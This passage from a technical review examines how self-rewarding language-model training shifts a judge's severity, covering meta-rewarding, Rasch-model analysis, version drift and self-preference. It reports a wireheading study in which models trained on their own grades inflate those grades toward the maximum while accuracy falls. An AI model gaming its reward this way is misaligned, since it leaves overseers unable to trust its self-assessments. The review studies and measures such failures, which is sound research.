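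Gandhi and colleagues counter leniency by requiring a criterion to pass in all three calls to the judge, which makes the judge more severe. If the three calls erred independently, the rate of wrong passes would fall from 30.4% to 2.8%, and the rate of wrong fails would rise from 1.3% to 3.8%. Repeated calls to one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller. This version also let the judge reason before grading, and the trained model completed 81.1% of the tasks in AppWorld's standard test, up from 69.4% before training. When the judge used a single call and no reasoning, the trained model completed 79.3%. Training on the tasks' actual success checks produced 80.0%, about the same as training on the model's own grades.

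### Training the grades themselves

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the training pairs contain answers but no gradings, so any change in severity is a side effect of training on answers. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, also trained the model on gradings, because they expected the actor to stop improving if the judge did not improve too. They added a third role, the meta-judge, which reads two gradings of the same answer and decides which applies the rubric more accurately.

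The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and first gave it some training in grading answers. In each of four iterations, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose grades varied most, had the meta-judge compare its gradings two at a time, and turned the results into Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players. DPO then made gradings like the highest-scoring one more likely and gradings like the lowest-scoring one less likely. Only the first two iterations included this judge training, and the last two trained the actor alone.

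When a judge grades two answers, its leniency cancels out, leaving the difference in their quality. Leniency doesn't cancel out when a meta-judge compares two gradings of the same answer, because the answer's quality is constant and the gradings differ in how generous they are. A meta-judge that tends to choose the higher grade therefore trains the judge to be lenient.

Wu and colleagues' meta-judge chose the higher grade 63% of the time in the first iteration and 98% in the second. Its choices also came to depend less on content in general. When the two grades were equal, the rate at which it chose whichever grading came first rose from 48% to 88%.

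The researchers tested how this changed the judge by having its successive versions grade anchor answers from the original Llama model. The mean grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in two iterations.

A mean grade $m$ on a 1–5 scale converts roughly to logits as

$$\ln\frac{m-1}{5-m}.$$

This gives 1.24 logits for a mean score of 4.1 and 2.51 for a mean score of 4.7, so the judge became about 1.3 logits more lenient. A shift of that size multiplies the odds of each score relative to the score below it by about 3.7.

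The conversion matches the Rasch model exactly only if the thresholds are at −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39. The thresholds in the worked example are close to these and would also give about 1.3, but nobody has estimated this judge's actual thresholds. Variation in answer quality makes a shift look smaller than it is. If half the answers have a quality of 0 and half a quality of 3, a true shift of one logit comes out as 0.76. Rounding also matters near the ceiling, where a mean of 4.75 instead of 4.7 would add 0.2 logits. The judge also began giving grades such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points, and a change in severity alone can't produce new categories. So 1.3 logits is a reasonable estimate of the size of the change, but it doesn't show that the judge also began using the scale differently.

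According to Wu and colleagues, the drift towards high grades made the scores saturate sooner and left the judge less able to tell answers apart. The in-between grades may have offset this a little, since they gave the judge more ways to separate good answers from very good ones.

A more direct way to teach leniency is to use the grade as the reward and train the model on the grading step. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, did this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. (Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) The model did a task, graded its own work from 0 to 1, and was trained on both steps. A grade of 1 then gives more reward than any honest grade below it, however bad the answer is. Subtracting a running average of past rewards does not prevent this, because the grade is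 now one of the model's actions. Training makes grades above the average more likely, which raises the average, and the process repeats until the grades reach 1.

Africa and Ting compared training in which self-grades set the reward with a condition that used the same prompts but took the reward from the true score and ignored the self-grade. On one-sentence news summaries, self-grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. They measured accuracy by word overlap with a reference summary, which can be low even for good summaries, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either figure. Some of that difference comes from worse summaries. In the Llama runs, accuracy was about 0.05 when self-grades set the reward, compared with about 0.20 in a control without self-grading.

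The inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and become lenient at the same time.

### Better ranking alongside greater leniency

Wu and colleagues also checked how often their judge agreed with humans, and with GPT-4, on which of two answers was better. They ran ordinary self-rewarding training for comparison. The table gives the percentage agreement. Iteration 0 is the judge before either kind of training.

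| Iteration | Humans: self-rewarding | Humans: meta-rewarding | GPT-4: self-rewarding | GPT-4: meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 1 | 63.0 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 2 | 64.1 | 66.6 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| 3 | 60.2 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| 4 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 53.0 | 57.4 |

Each figure in the GPT-4 columns comes from 170 pairs, so it has a standard error of almost four points, and most of the changes could be noise. Agreement with humans peaked at iteration 2 and then fell back to where it began. Wu and colleagues suspect it fell because the model's answers had by then become too different from the human-ranked ones.

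Over two iterations, the judge became about 1.3 logits more lenient, while its agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% to 66.6%. Anyone tracking only agreement would have concluded that the judge was improving and missed the change in severity.

Another of the paper's tests is closer to how training uses the judge. The judge picked the best and the worst of seven answers by the original Llama model, and GPT-4 then compared the two. GPT-4 agreed with the judge 61.7% of the time before training and 64.5% after four iterations of meta-rewarding, a small gain. The actor improved a lot, even though the judge had become much more lenient. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a rival's, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding training with the same control on answer length reached 35.5%.

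Yuan and colleagues measured their judge with five statistics, all of them based on human rankings of 2.85 answers per prompt on average.

| Measure | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whole ranking exactly right | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
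| Answers graded 5 that humans ranked best | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

The first four depend only on the order of the grades, so leniency can affect them only by creating ties at the top of the scale.

The last measure can partly reflect leniency, because a judge that gives more 5s will give some to second-best answers. If the judge gave every answer a 5, it would fall to about 35%, since only one answer in 2.85 is the best. The measure dropped slightly between the second and third checkpoints, while the others rose or held steady. Leniency could explain the drop, but a change of about one point could also be chance. The measure might also stay the same if a judge became both more lenient and better at spotting the best answer.

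These figures support Yuan and colleagues' main claim about judging, that the judge got better at ranking without any new grading examples. The researchers suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows the grading prompt better. Evaluators other than the model itself also found that its answers improved. GPT-4 preferred the third checkpoint's answers to the second's in 47.7% of comparisons and the second's in 12.5%, and the researchers favoured later checkpoints in blind comparisons. The answers more than doubled in length between the first checkpoint and the third, which may have helped the later checkpoints win.

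### Successive checkpoints on the same answers

CREAM, a self-rewarding method that Wang, He and colleagues (2024) designed for models of about 7 billion parameters, already has two checkpoints assess the same answers. The current checkpoint writes the answers, and both it and its predecessor rank them. If the rankings disagree, the answers are probably about equally good, so the model should not learn a strong preference between them.

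Small models are unreliable at following a grading prompt, so CREAM works out each checkpoint's preferences from its probabilities instead. The reward for an answer is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

which measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the reference model. The agreement between the two rankings sets a weight $C$ between 0 and 1. The loss for a pair is then $C$ times the usual DPO loss plus $1 - C$ times the DPO loss with the pair reversed. Ordinary DPO always gains from widening the gap in reward between the two answers. The mixed loss is lowest when the gap, after scaling by $\beta$, equals $\ln[C/(1-C)]$. That is 1.39 when $C$ is 0.8, and zero when $C$ is 0.5, where the model aims for no preference at all.

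CREAM's check compares rankings, so it too would miss a uniform shift. But a version that used rubric grades could measure drift with little extra computation, because both checkpoints would already have graded the same answers. The difference between their average grades would estimate the change in severity, though it would also include any extra credit the current checkpoint gives its own answers.

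Wang, He and colleagues built CREAM because the gains from self-rewarding can fade after a few iterations in small models, which they attribute to accumulating errors in the rewards. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran standard self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B and compared the preferences implied by the model's grades with those implied by its probabilities. On new pairs, the two disagreed 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the time over three iterations, about the rate expected by chance.

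A trained model's probabilities usually match the labels it was trained on, which here came from the previous checkpoint. Yet even on the pairs from the previous round, disagreement was 48% to 50%. Zhou, Guo and colleagues infer that the current judge often contradicts its predecessor, either because it has improved or because neither judge was very good. If the second explanation is right, severity matters little for this model, since making nearly random grades stricter or more lenient would not make them useful. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge ordered about 80% of pairs correctly.

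Gandhi and colleagues came closest to following a judge's severity through training. For each of 100 training steps, they sent the original grading prompts, word for word, to the checkpoint from the step before and compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, their outside judge. Overall, the checkpoints passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but this rate rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last. The share of GPT-5.4's passes that the checkpoints failed stayed flat, below 5% at every step.

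In logits, the rise in wrong passes is

$$\ln\frac{0.349}{0.651} - \ln\frac{0.221}{0.779} = 0.64.$$

This estimate of drift is confounded because each step had different attempts and criteria. GPT-5.4 failed 31.5% of the criteria in the first quarter and 23.8% in the last, and Gandhi and colleagues think the later criteria called for finer distinctions. Finer distinctions alone should have increased both wrong passes and wrong fails, while leniency alone should have increased wrong passes and reduced wrong fails. Wrong passes increased and wrong fails did not change, as a mixture of the two would produce, so part of the 0.64 is probably leniency, but these data can't show how much. Sending one fixed batch of the stored prompts to every checkpoint would remove the ambiguity.

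GPT-5.4 supplied the rewards in this run, so the training did not reward the model for being lenient. Any change in its severity would have been a by-product of learning to do the tasks. The result is therefore little evidence of how far a judge drifts when its own grades are the rewards.

### The narrowing gap between preferred and rejected answers

Self-rewarding training can also lose its signal because the preferred and rejected answers become too alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama3.1-8B on its own grades and had a fixed outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, score both kinds of answer at every iteration. The gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine. Drift in the model's own severity can't have directly caused this, since the outside judge stayed the same.

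The ceiling of the outside judge's scale may account for part of the narrowing gap between the two answers' scores. With the thresholds from the worked example, the same one-logit difference in quality produces a gap of 0.87 points between answers with qualities of 0 and 1, but only 0.13 points between answers with qualities of 3 and 4. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that answers tend to score consistently high as training proceeds. But they also found that the model's internal representations of the two answers, which don't depend on any grading scale, grew more similar as well.

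Similar answers weaken DPO's updates. Each update is the difference between two directions, one that makes the preferred answer more likely and one that makes the rejected answer more likely, multiplied by a factor that depends on how far the model already separates the pair. If the answers have nearly the same representation, the difference between the directions is close to zero. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the representations.

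In practice, though, the model kept learning. Under ordinary self-rewarding training, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% at the start to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% over four iterations. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, its score rose from 6.3 to 9.4, then fell to 8.8.

To keep the rejected answers worse than the preferred ones, one method draws some of them from the original model. It also trains a temporary "future" model to supply better preferred answers. Two iterations of this method used about as much compute as four ordinary ones and reached a win rate of 27.9%. The current checkpoint grades all the candidates, so uniform leniency still cancels out when their scores are compared.

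This method also produces the data needed to check for drift. At every iteration, the current judge grades answers by the original model, and those answers can serve as anchors. The prompts are new each time, but the sets should be about equally difficult if the researchers split a single pool at random. A rise in the original model's average grade would then suggest that the judge has become more lenient.

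### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated self-rewarding leads to a stable result under certain conditions. Their reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, not a rubric score. Each update depends only on differences in reward, so a constant added to every reward would also cancel here.

Their theorem concerns how much probability the final model gives to its own most likely answer. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the share of prompts on which that probability is $1-\delta$ or less is, with high probability and up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

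$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + r^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\right], \qquad r = \left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Both must be above zero. The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer, so it is large when the starting model is unsure. The theorem also assumes that the model class includes the ideal result of the update, and that the regularization parameter is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

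Fu and colleagues emphasize the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They take this to mean that iteration overcomes a poor start. A companion result shows that a single round can fail often when $\kappa_0$ is large relative to $n$.

The theorem supports that reading less strongly than it seems to. The minimum $c$ is taken over a set that includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the second term can't exceed the first even when $T$ is 1. Further rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. For example, with $c = 0.01$ and $n = 5{,}000$, the bracketed expression is at most 0.28 after one round and about 0.15 after four.

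The guarantee also concerns confidence, not quality. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, so the odds favour the wrong answer by 1.5 to 1. If the reward and the penalty for moving away from the current model have equal weight, each ideal update squares these odds, to 2.25, then 5.06, then 25.6. After three rounds the wrong answer has a probability of 96%, which counts as a success under the theorem. A right answer that started at 60% would gain in the same way, so this form of self-rewarding helps most when the model's first choice is usually correct.

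## Changes that one severity number cannot describe

In the many-facet Rasch model, a new checkpoint can differ from its predecessor only in severity, which is a single number. A severity estimate can therefore miss changes that affect some answers more than others, and these changes do not cancel out in training as a uniform change in severity often does.

### Origin, order and resolution

Suppose a judge scores five anchor answers from 1 to 10, and three possible successors score the same answers.

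| Judge | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Successor with a moved origin | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Successor with a changed order | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Successor with lost resolution | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

All three successor judges score answers one point higher on average than the old judge, so they look equally lenient. The judge whose origin moved gives every answer one more point. The judge whose order changed ranks the answers differently, moving A from worst to second best. The judge that lost resolution gives most answers the same score.

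If these were five answers to one prompt, DPO would train the model to prefer E to A under both the old judge and the judge with a moved origin. Under the judge with a changed order, it would train the model to prefer C to B. If the loop had sampled only B, C and D, the judge with lost resolution would leave no pair to train on.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, proposed these three categories. They write a judge's score for $x$ as

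$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big),$$

where $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of $x$ on each criterion, $w$ holds the weights of the criteria, $b$ is an offset, and $g$ is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A change in $b$ moves the origin. A change in the relative weights alters the order, and a flatter $g$ loses resolution.

Suppose answer A scores 4 for evidence and 2 for novelty, while answer B scores 2 and 5. A judge that weights evidence at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 gives A an overall score of 3.4 and B 2.9. If training swaps the weights, A gets 2.6 and B gets 4.1.

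Recalibration means converting one judge's scores to another's scale with a fixed rule, such as "add one point". It can correct a uniform shift in scores but not a change in how answers are ranked, because any rule that gives higher new scores to higher old scores preserves their order. Zhang and Yang prove that, if answers vary enough across the criteria, such a rule can convert one judge's scores to the other's only if both judges give the criteria the same relative weights. Recalibration also can't restore lost resolution, because three answers that all scored 6 will all get the same new score.

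### Three version changes

Zhang and Yang looked for these changes in three pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer version from the same family. The models scored 348 research proposals that were based on machine-learning conference submissions and also had scores from human reviewers. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary.

The table gives the change in severity in standard deviations of the scores, where negative numbers mean the judge became more lenient. The next columns use Kendall's tau to compare rankings of the wider pool. The last column gives the turnover in the top 30% of proposals, minus the turnover when one version scored the pool twice.

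| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Tau, same version twice (old / new) | Tau, old against new | Extra turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.61 | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.51 | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 0.34 / 0.76 | 0.19 | 14 points |

Qwen's change comes closest to a moved origin. The new version was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals, by 0.23, 0.37 and 0.41 standard deviations respectively. Yet a straight-line conversion from old to new scores removed less than 8% of the spread in the differences between versions. Zhang and Yang take this as a sign that the scores of individual proposals could not be corrected. This is weak evidence in Qwen's case, because when both versions scored the pool again, the two sets of differences correlated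 at only 0.25. Most of the spread was therefore chance variation, which no conversion could remove.

Gemma's average severity changed little, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter with the proposals that reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient with those they rated highest. A single severity number cannot describe both changes, and the measured drift would depend on which answers the researcher used as anchors. If the anchors were all weak and the later answers all strong, correcting for the measured drift would move the scores in the wrong direction.

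The reversal alone doesn't prove that the order changed, though. If a judge's scores for three answers go from 4, 5 and 6 to 3, 5 and 7, it has become stricter with the weakest answer and more lenient with the strongest, but it still ranks them the same way. Some of this stretching probably happened, because Gemma 3 had scored the anchors in a narrow range, from 6 to 8. The tau of 0.51 is better evidence that the order changed, because it should be roughly between 0.70 and 0.82 if the two versions differed only in stretch and random noise.

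The new order also seems better. Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models.

The new version of Mistral lost resolution, giving 93% of the pool the same score. Its written rationales were still specific to each proposal and shared very little wording, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. When asked only to list defects, it found an average of 8.75 in the flawed anchors and 8.0 in the clean ones, while its predecessor had found more in the clean ones. The new version could therefore still tell the proposals apart to some extent, but its scores no longer reflected the differences.

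Training itself caused a milder loss of resolution in Wu and colleagues' meta-rewarded judge, whose grades clustered near the top of the scale. The three version changes are less direct evidence, because each involved far more than one round of self-rewarding.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang suggest that developers run a small audit on fixed anchors before a new judge scores anything important. It takes about 200 grading calls and asks three questions in this order:

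1. Has the judge lost resolution? The answer is yes if more than half of its scores take one value, or if the gap between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations. The developer should then not use the judge.
2. Has the order changed? The answer is yes if the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's ranking agrees with its own second attempt. The developer should then rescore the old material or keep the old judge.
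3. Has the origin moved? The answer is yes if the versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions. The developer should then recalibrate on the anchors.

Resolution comes first because a ranking means little when most answers tie. Order comes before origin because matching two judges' averages would hide that they prefer different answers.

The thresholds are conventions that Zhang and Yang settled after seeing some of the data. The 0.30 cut-off is fragile. Mistral's gap was 0.24, but when the researchers resampled the anchors, it fell below the cut-off only 51% of the time. The share of scores that landed on a single value was a much clearer warning. About 24 anchors were enough for the judges that still worked, if the set always included both clean and flawed proposals.

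The researchers then fixed the thresholds and tested them on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek V4's larger "pro" model was 0.42 more lenient than its "flash" model. In both cases the audit found no loss of resolution and recommended recalibration. On a larger pool, the GPT shift was 0.73, so the anchors had understated it. Recalibration cut disagreement over accept-or-reject decisions from 33% to 19%.

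These trials tested the thresholds in the first and third questions. The second question has a more basic problem, because it sets no minimum size for a change. In all three open-weight pairs and the GPT pair, the old and new versions agreed less with each other than each did with itself (for GPT, a tau of 0.85 on the anchors, against 0.89 and 0.92). Applied literally, the audit would not have reached its third question for any of these pairs, including Qwen, the example of a moved origin. To be usable, the second question needs a tolerance, such as an extra turnover of 20 points, which Gemma exceeds and Qwen does not.

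In self-rewarding training, the developer should also respond differently to a change in ranking than to a change in severity. Training is meant to improve the judge, and a judge can't get better at ranking answers without changing the order of some. The developer should compare both checkpoints' rankings of the anchors with human scores before deciding which checkpoint to keep. If the new judge ranks worse or has lost resolution, the previous checkpoint can grade the new actor's answers.

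### What the extended Rasch models catch

Psychometricians have extended the Rasch model to describe judges who differ in more than severity. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, give each judge a discrimination $\eta_j$ and a separate set of thresholds $\tau_{jk}$. Without a further discrimination term for the task, their model is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \eta_j\,(\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_{jk}).$$

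Judge-specific thresholds can describe a collapse like Mistral's. Suppose a judge on a five-point scale has thresholds of −7, −6, −5 and 5. A score of 4 then covers the range from −5 to 5, and the judge gives it about 95% of the time to answers of quality −2 and 2 alike. Uto and Ueno tested this with human raters by telling one of them to give 2s and 4s to more than half of a set of essays. That rater's estimated thresholds were −1.89, −0.20, −0.77 and 2.86. The gap between the last two gives 4 a wide range, and the second and third are in reverse order, which leaves little room for 3.

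Discrimination describes how sharply a judge's scores respond to quality. With the evenly spaced thresholds from the earlier worked example, doubling the discrimination lowers the expected score of an answer of quality −2 from 1.52 to 1.29 and raises that of an answer of quality 2 from 4.48 to 4.71. Higher discrimination can therefore account for the stretching part of Gemma's change. Low discrimination makes grades more random and spreads them over the scale, so it is a different fault from a collapse onto one score. Discrimination estimates do not always match expectations. Uto and Ueno told three raters to read each essay in under 15 seconds, but the estimates did not show these raters to be inconsistent.

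With a judge-by-criterion term, the model can describe a judge that becomes stricter about accuracy and more lenient about style. The term needs a separate grade for each criterion, so it doesn't help when there is only one overall grade. It also can't describe answers changing order, because each answer still has only one quality and the term shifts all answers equally on a given criterion. To describe a swap like the one between A and B, the model needs a separate quality for each answer on each criterion, or terms for particular kinds of answer.

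Cong and colleagues tried adding a judge-by-criterion term to their model of news-summary ratings. They measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion were from the model's predictions, to see whether humans and language models had trouble with the same cases. Even with the extra term, the rank correlation between the two groups was only 0.12. Excluding the judges with poor infit or outfit didn't bring the two groups closer either.

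A model with more parameters per judge needs more ratings to estimate them. On a five-point scale, the basic model has one parameter per judge, and adding discrimination and separate thresholds raises that to five. With 30 people, three tasks and five raters, Uto and Ueno's simulations produced typical errors of 0.09 for severity, 0.34 for thresholds and 0.39 for discrimination. With 100 people and five tasks, the errors fell to 0.08, 0.18 and 0.13. Severity was therefore easy to estimate even in the larger model, but a run with 100 anchors and one grade per anchor has only a fifth as many ratings per judge as the 100-person simulation.

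The benefit depends on what the researcher wants to know. In another of Uto and Ueno's simulations, 60% of raters were both erratic and prone to overusing a few scores. Ability estimates correlated with the true values at 0.977 under the full model and 0.954 under a model without discrimination, so omitting discrimination barely affected the ranking. Severity estimates can be affected more. In *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, ignoring that some judges are severe only at certain score boundaries biased the estimates of their overall severity.

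### Extending the model or rejecting the judge

Some psychometricians object to these extensions in principle. Andrich (2002), in *Understanding resistance to the data-model relationship in Rasch's paradigm*, argues that the case for Rasch models rests on Rasch's requirement that a comparison between two things should not depend on who or what was used to compare them. The case does not depend on how well the models describe any set of data. On this view, misfit indicates a problem with the judge. *Fits about "Misfit"* compares it to noticing that a tape measure has stretched, when the sensible response is to get another one.

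The algebra gives this position some support. If an old judge has a discrimination of 1 and a new judge a discrimination of 2, the difference between their log odds is $\theta_n$ plus a constant. How much more lenient the new judge is therefore depends on the level of quality, whereas with equal discrimination it would be the same at every level. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, make a similar point about physical measurement, where one more unit adds the same amount however much there already is.

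Critics reply that the Rasch model has no special claim to be the right one. *Rasch still does not fit* cites a paper by Harvey Goldstein in which another one-dimensional model fitted the same data just as well and gave very different estimates of ability. Eckes and Jin (2021) object on practical grounds that a severity-only model does not measure centrality directly, so analysts have to look for it afterwards in the fit statistics. In *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, Jin and Eckes (2022) instead place each rater on a scale from strong centrality to its opposite, a preference for extreme scores.

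Andrich, in *Controversy and the Rasch model*, describes the two sides of the argument as incompatible paradigms in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense, so more data may never settle it.

For self-rewarding checkpoints, both positions have a serious weakness. Rejecting every judge that misfits could mean rejecting one that misfits because it improved, as Gemma 4 apparently did. But extending the model to fit a judge's changes can hide a problem. In Uto and Ueno's model, a judge's discrimination also sets how much its scores count towards the estimated quality of an answer, so a judge with a discrimination of 2 counts twice as much as one with a discrimination of 1. Judges that agree with the rest of the panel get high discrimination estimates. If four similar late checkpoints outnumber one early checkpoint, their shared preferences could therefore come to determine the quality estimates.

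A reasonable compromise is to estimate severity with the basic model, use misfit as a warning, and fit the extensions to find out what changed. Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)* gives one specification that treats a judge-by-item effect as a bias term and another that lets it alter the measures. The bias term is safer here because it captures the judge's unusual severity or leniency on an item without changing the measured quality of the answers. Fixing the anchors' quality at human-scored values also prevents any group of checkpoints from redefining quality.

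### Whether severity belongs to the model or to the model with its prompt

A judge's scores can change even when its weights do not. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made small edits to grading prompts and compared the results for seven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer systems have since replaced. One edit added typing errors, another added line breaks, and a third replaced five words with synonyms. The researchers then fitted a graded-response model, a relative of the Rasch model in which the probability of a score of at least $k$ is

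$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta_p(\theta_n - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

Each wording $p$ has its own discrimination $\eta_p$ and thresholds $\beta_{pk}$, while the quality of an answer stays the same across wordings.

To measure stability, Choi and colleagues grouped the answers by score and calculated how much estimated quality varied within the groups. They did this for each wording and divided the standard deviation of the results by their mean. They counted a ratio below 0.10 as stable and also required a reliability of at least 0.7.

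No judge met both standards on every criterion. When GPT-4o graded summaries, its ratio was 0.05 for relevance but 0.29 for coherence, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.60 for fluency. Gemini 2.5 Flash was fairly stable on most text criteria, but its ratio was 1.0 or more on every image task. More detailed instructions usually helped. They lowered GPT-4o's ratio for the naturalness of dialogue from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for reasoning lowered it to 0.01. However, asking for reasoning raised Llama 4 Scout's ratio for coherence from 0.25 to 0.53.

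This ratio cannot detect a uniform shift in scores. If a typo made a judge add one point to every score, and no score was already at the maximum, each group would contain the same answers under a different label, and the ratio would stay the same. The thresholds would change, so a researcher who wants to know whether an edit changes severity should compare those.

Choi and colleagues regard a larger revision, such as rewriting whole sentences or reordering the rubric, as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests. Sachdeva and Boudol found changes in severity after reordering questions, and Sunkavalli found them after rewording a rubric, which supports this view. In Zhang and Yang's study, a paraphrase with the same meaning partly reversed Mistral's collapse, reducing the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to 65%. It had little effect on the spread of the older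 version's scores.

Other text in the prompt also changes a judge's scores. Zhang and Yang suspected that two versions of a model might disagree because their background knowledge differed, so they gave both the same facts about each proposal. This reduced the gap between the Qwen versions from 0.32 to 0.24 standard deviations. Uninformative facts on the same topic reduced it further, to 0.15, which suggests that the format of the added text had more effect than its content. Attaching a list of defects from a different proposal lowered the older Qwen's scores for clean proposals by 0.95 points and the newer one's by 0.30.

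Severity also depends on the material being judged. On code-review tasks, the new Mistral version still distinguished correct code from buggy code, and its most common score made up only 31% of its scores. Qwen's shift towards leniency shrank to only 0.08 standard deviations.

A severity estimate describes a model, a prompt and a kind of task together, so the anchors should include every kind of task in the training set. It also helps to grade the anchors with a second wording of the prompt. This takes 500 more grading calls for 100 anchors and five checkpoints, and it can show whether a collapse occurs only with the original wording. If it does, the developer can keep the checkpoint and switch to the second wording, but must then measure drift since the first checkpoint using grades that both checkpoints gave under that wording.

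## When the judge is also the author

A judge's severity can also depend on who wrote the answer. A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Self-rewarding training can't avoid this problem because the same model writes and grades each answer.

### A judge-by-author term

The many-facet Rasch model can include self-preference as one more term. When judge $j$ grades answer $n$, by author $a$, on criterion $i$,

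$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j + \phi_{ja} - \tau_k,$$

where $\phi_{ja}$ is the extra credit, in logits, that judge $j$ gives to answers by author $a$. Self-preference is $\phi_{jj}$. If it is 0.4, the odds of each score over the one below are about 1.5 times as high for the judge's own answers as for equally good answers by someone else.

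A model's high grades for its own answers can have other causes:

- General leniency raises the grades of every author, so it belongs in $\alpha_j$.
- Good answers deserve high grades. Their quality is in $\theta_n$, and other judges should grade them highly too.
- The judge may like a style that the model happens to write in, such as bulleted lists. Another author's bulleted answers would then get the same bonus.

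If several judges grade answers from several authors, a researcher can separate a judge's self-preference from its leniency and from the quality of the answers. Separating self-preference from a preference for a certain writing style is harder, because the researcher must rewrite the answers or find other authors who write the same way.

When a model grades only its own work, comparing its grades with an outside judge's can't distinguish general leniency from leniency towards its own work. Gandhi and colleagues' model graded its own attempts more leniently than GPT-5.4 did, but it graded no others, so its leniency could be of either kind.

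### Two judges and two actors

In the earlier cross-grading example, the two self-scores and the two cross-scores had the same sum. Suppose the new checkpoint's self-score is 1.7 instead of 1.3, with everything else unchanged:

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0 | 0.5 |
| New judge | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Each score is quality minus severity, plus self-preference on the diagonal. Let $s_1$ be the old checkpoint's self-preference and $s_2$ the new one's. Subtracting the cross-scores from the self-scores cancels both qualities and both severities:

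$$(0 + 1.7) - (0.8 + 0.5) = s_1 + s_2 = 0.4.$$

The surplus of 0.4 logits is the sum of the two self-preferences, and these data can't divide it between them. All of the following fit equally well:

| Old self-preference | New self-preference | Gain in leniency | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

This is the problem of disconnected subsets again. Once each self-score has its own unknown, only the cross-scores can link the two judges, and those scores share neither a judge nor an actor. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar model with a separate coefficient for every pairing of grader and author, and demonstrates it on simulated data. The model is Bayesian, so it would produce an estimate even for this grid, but the prior distributions would determine how the 0.4 is split.

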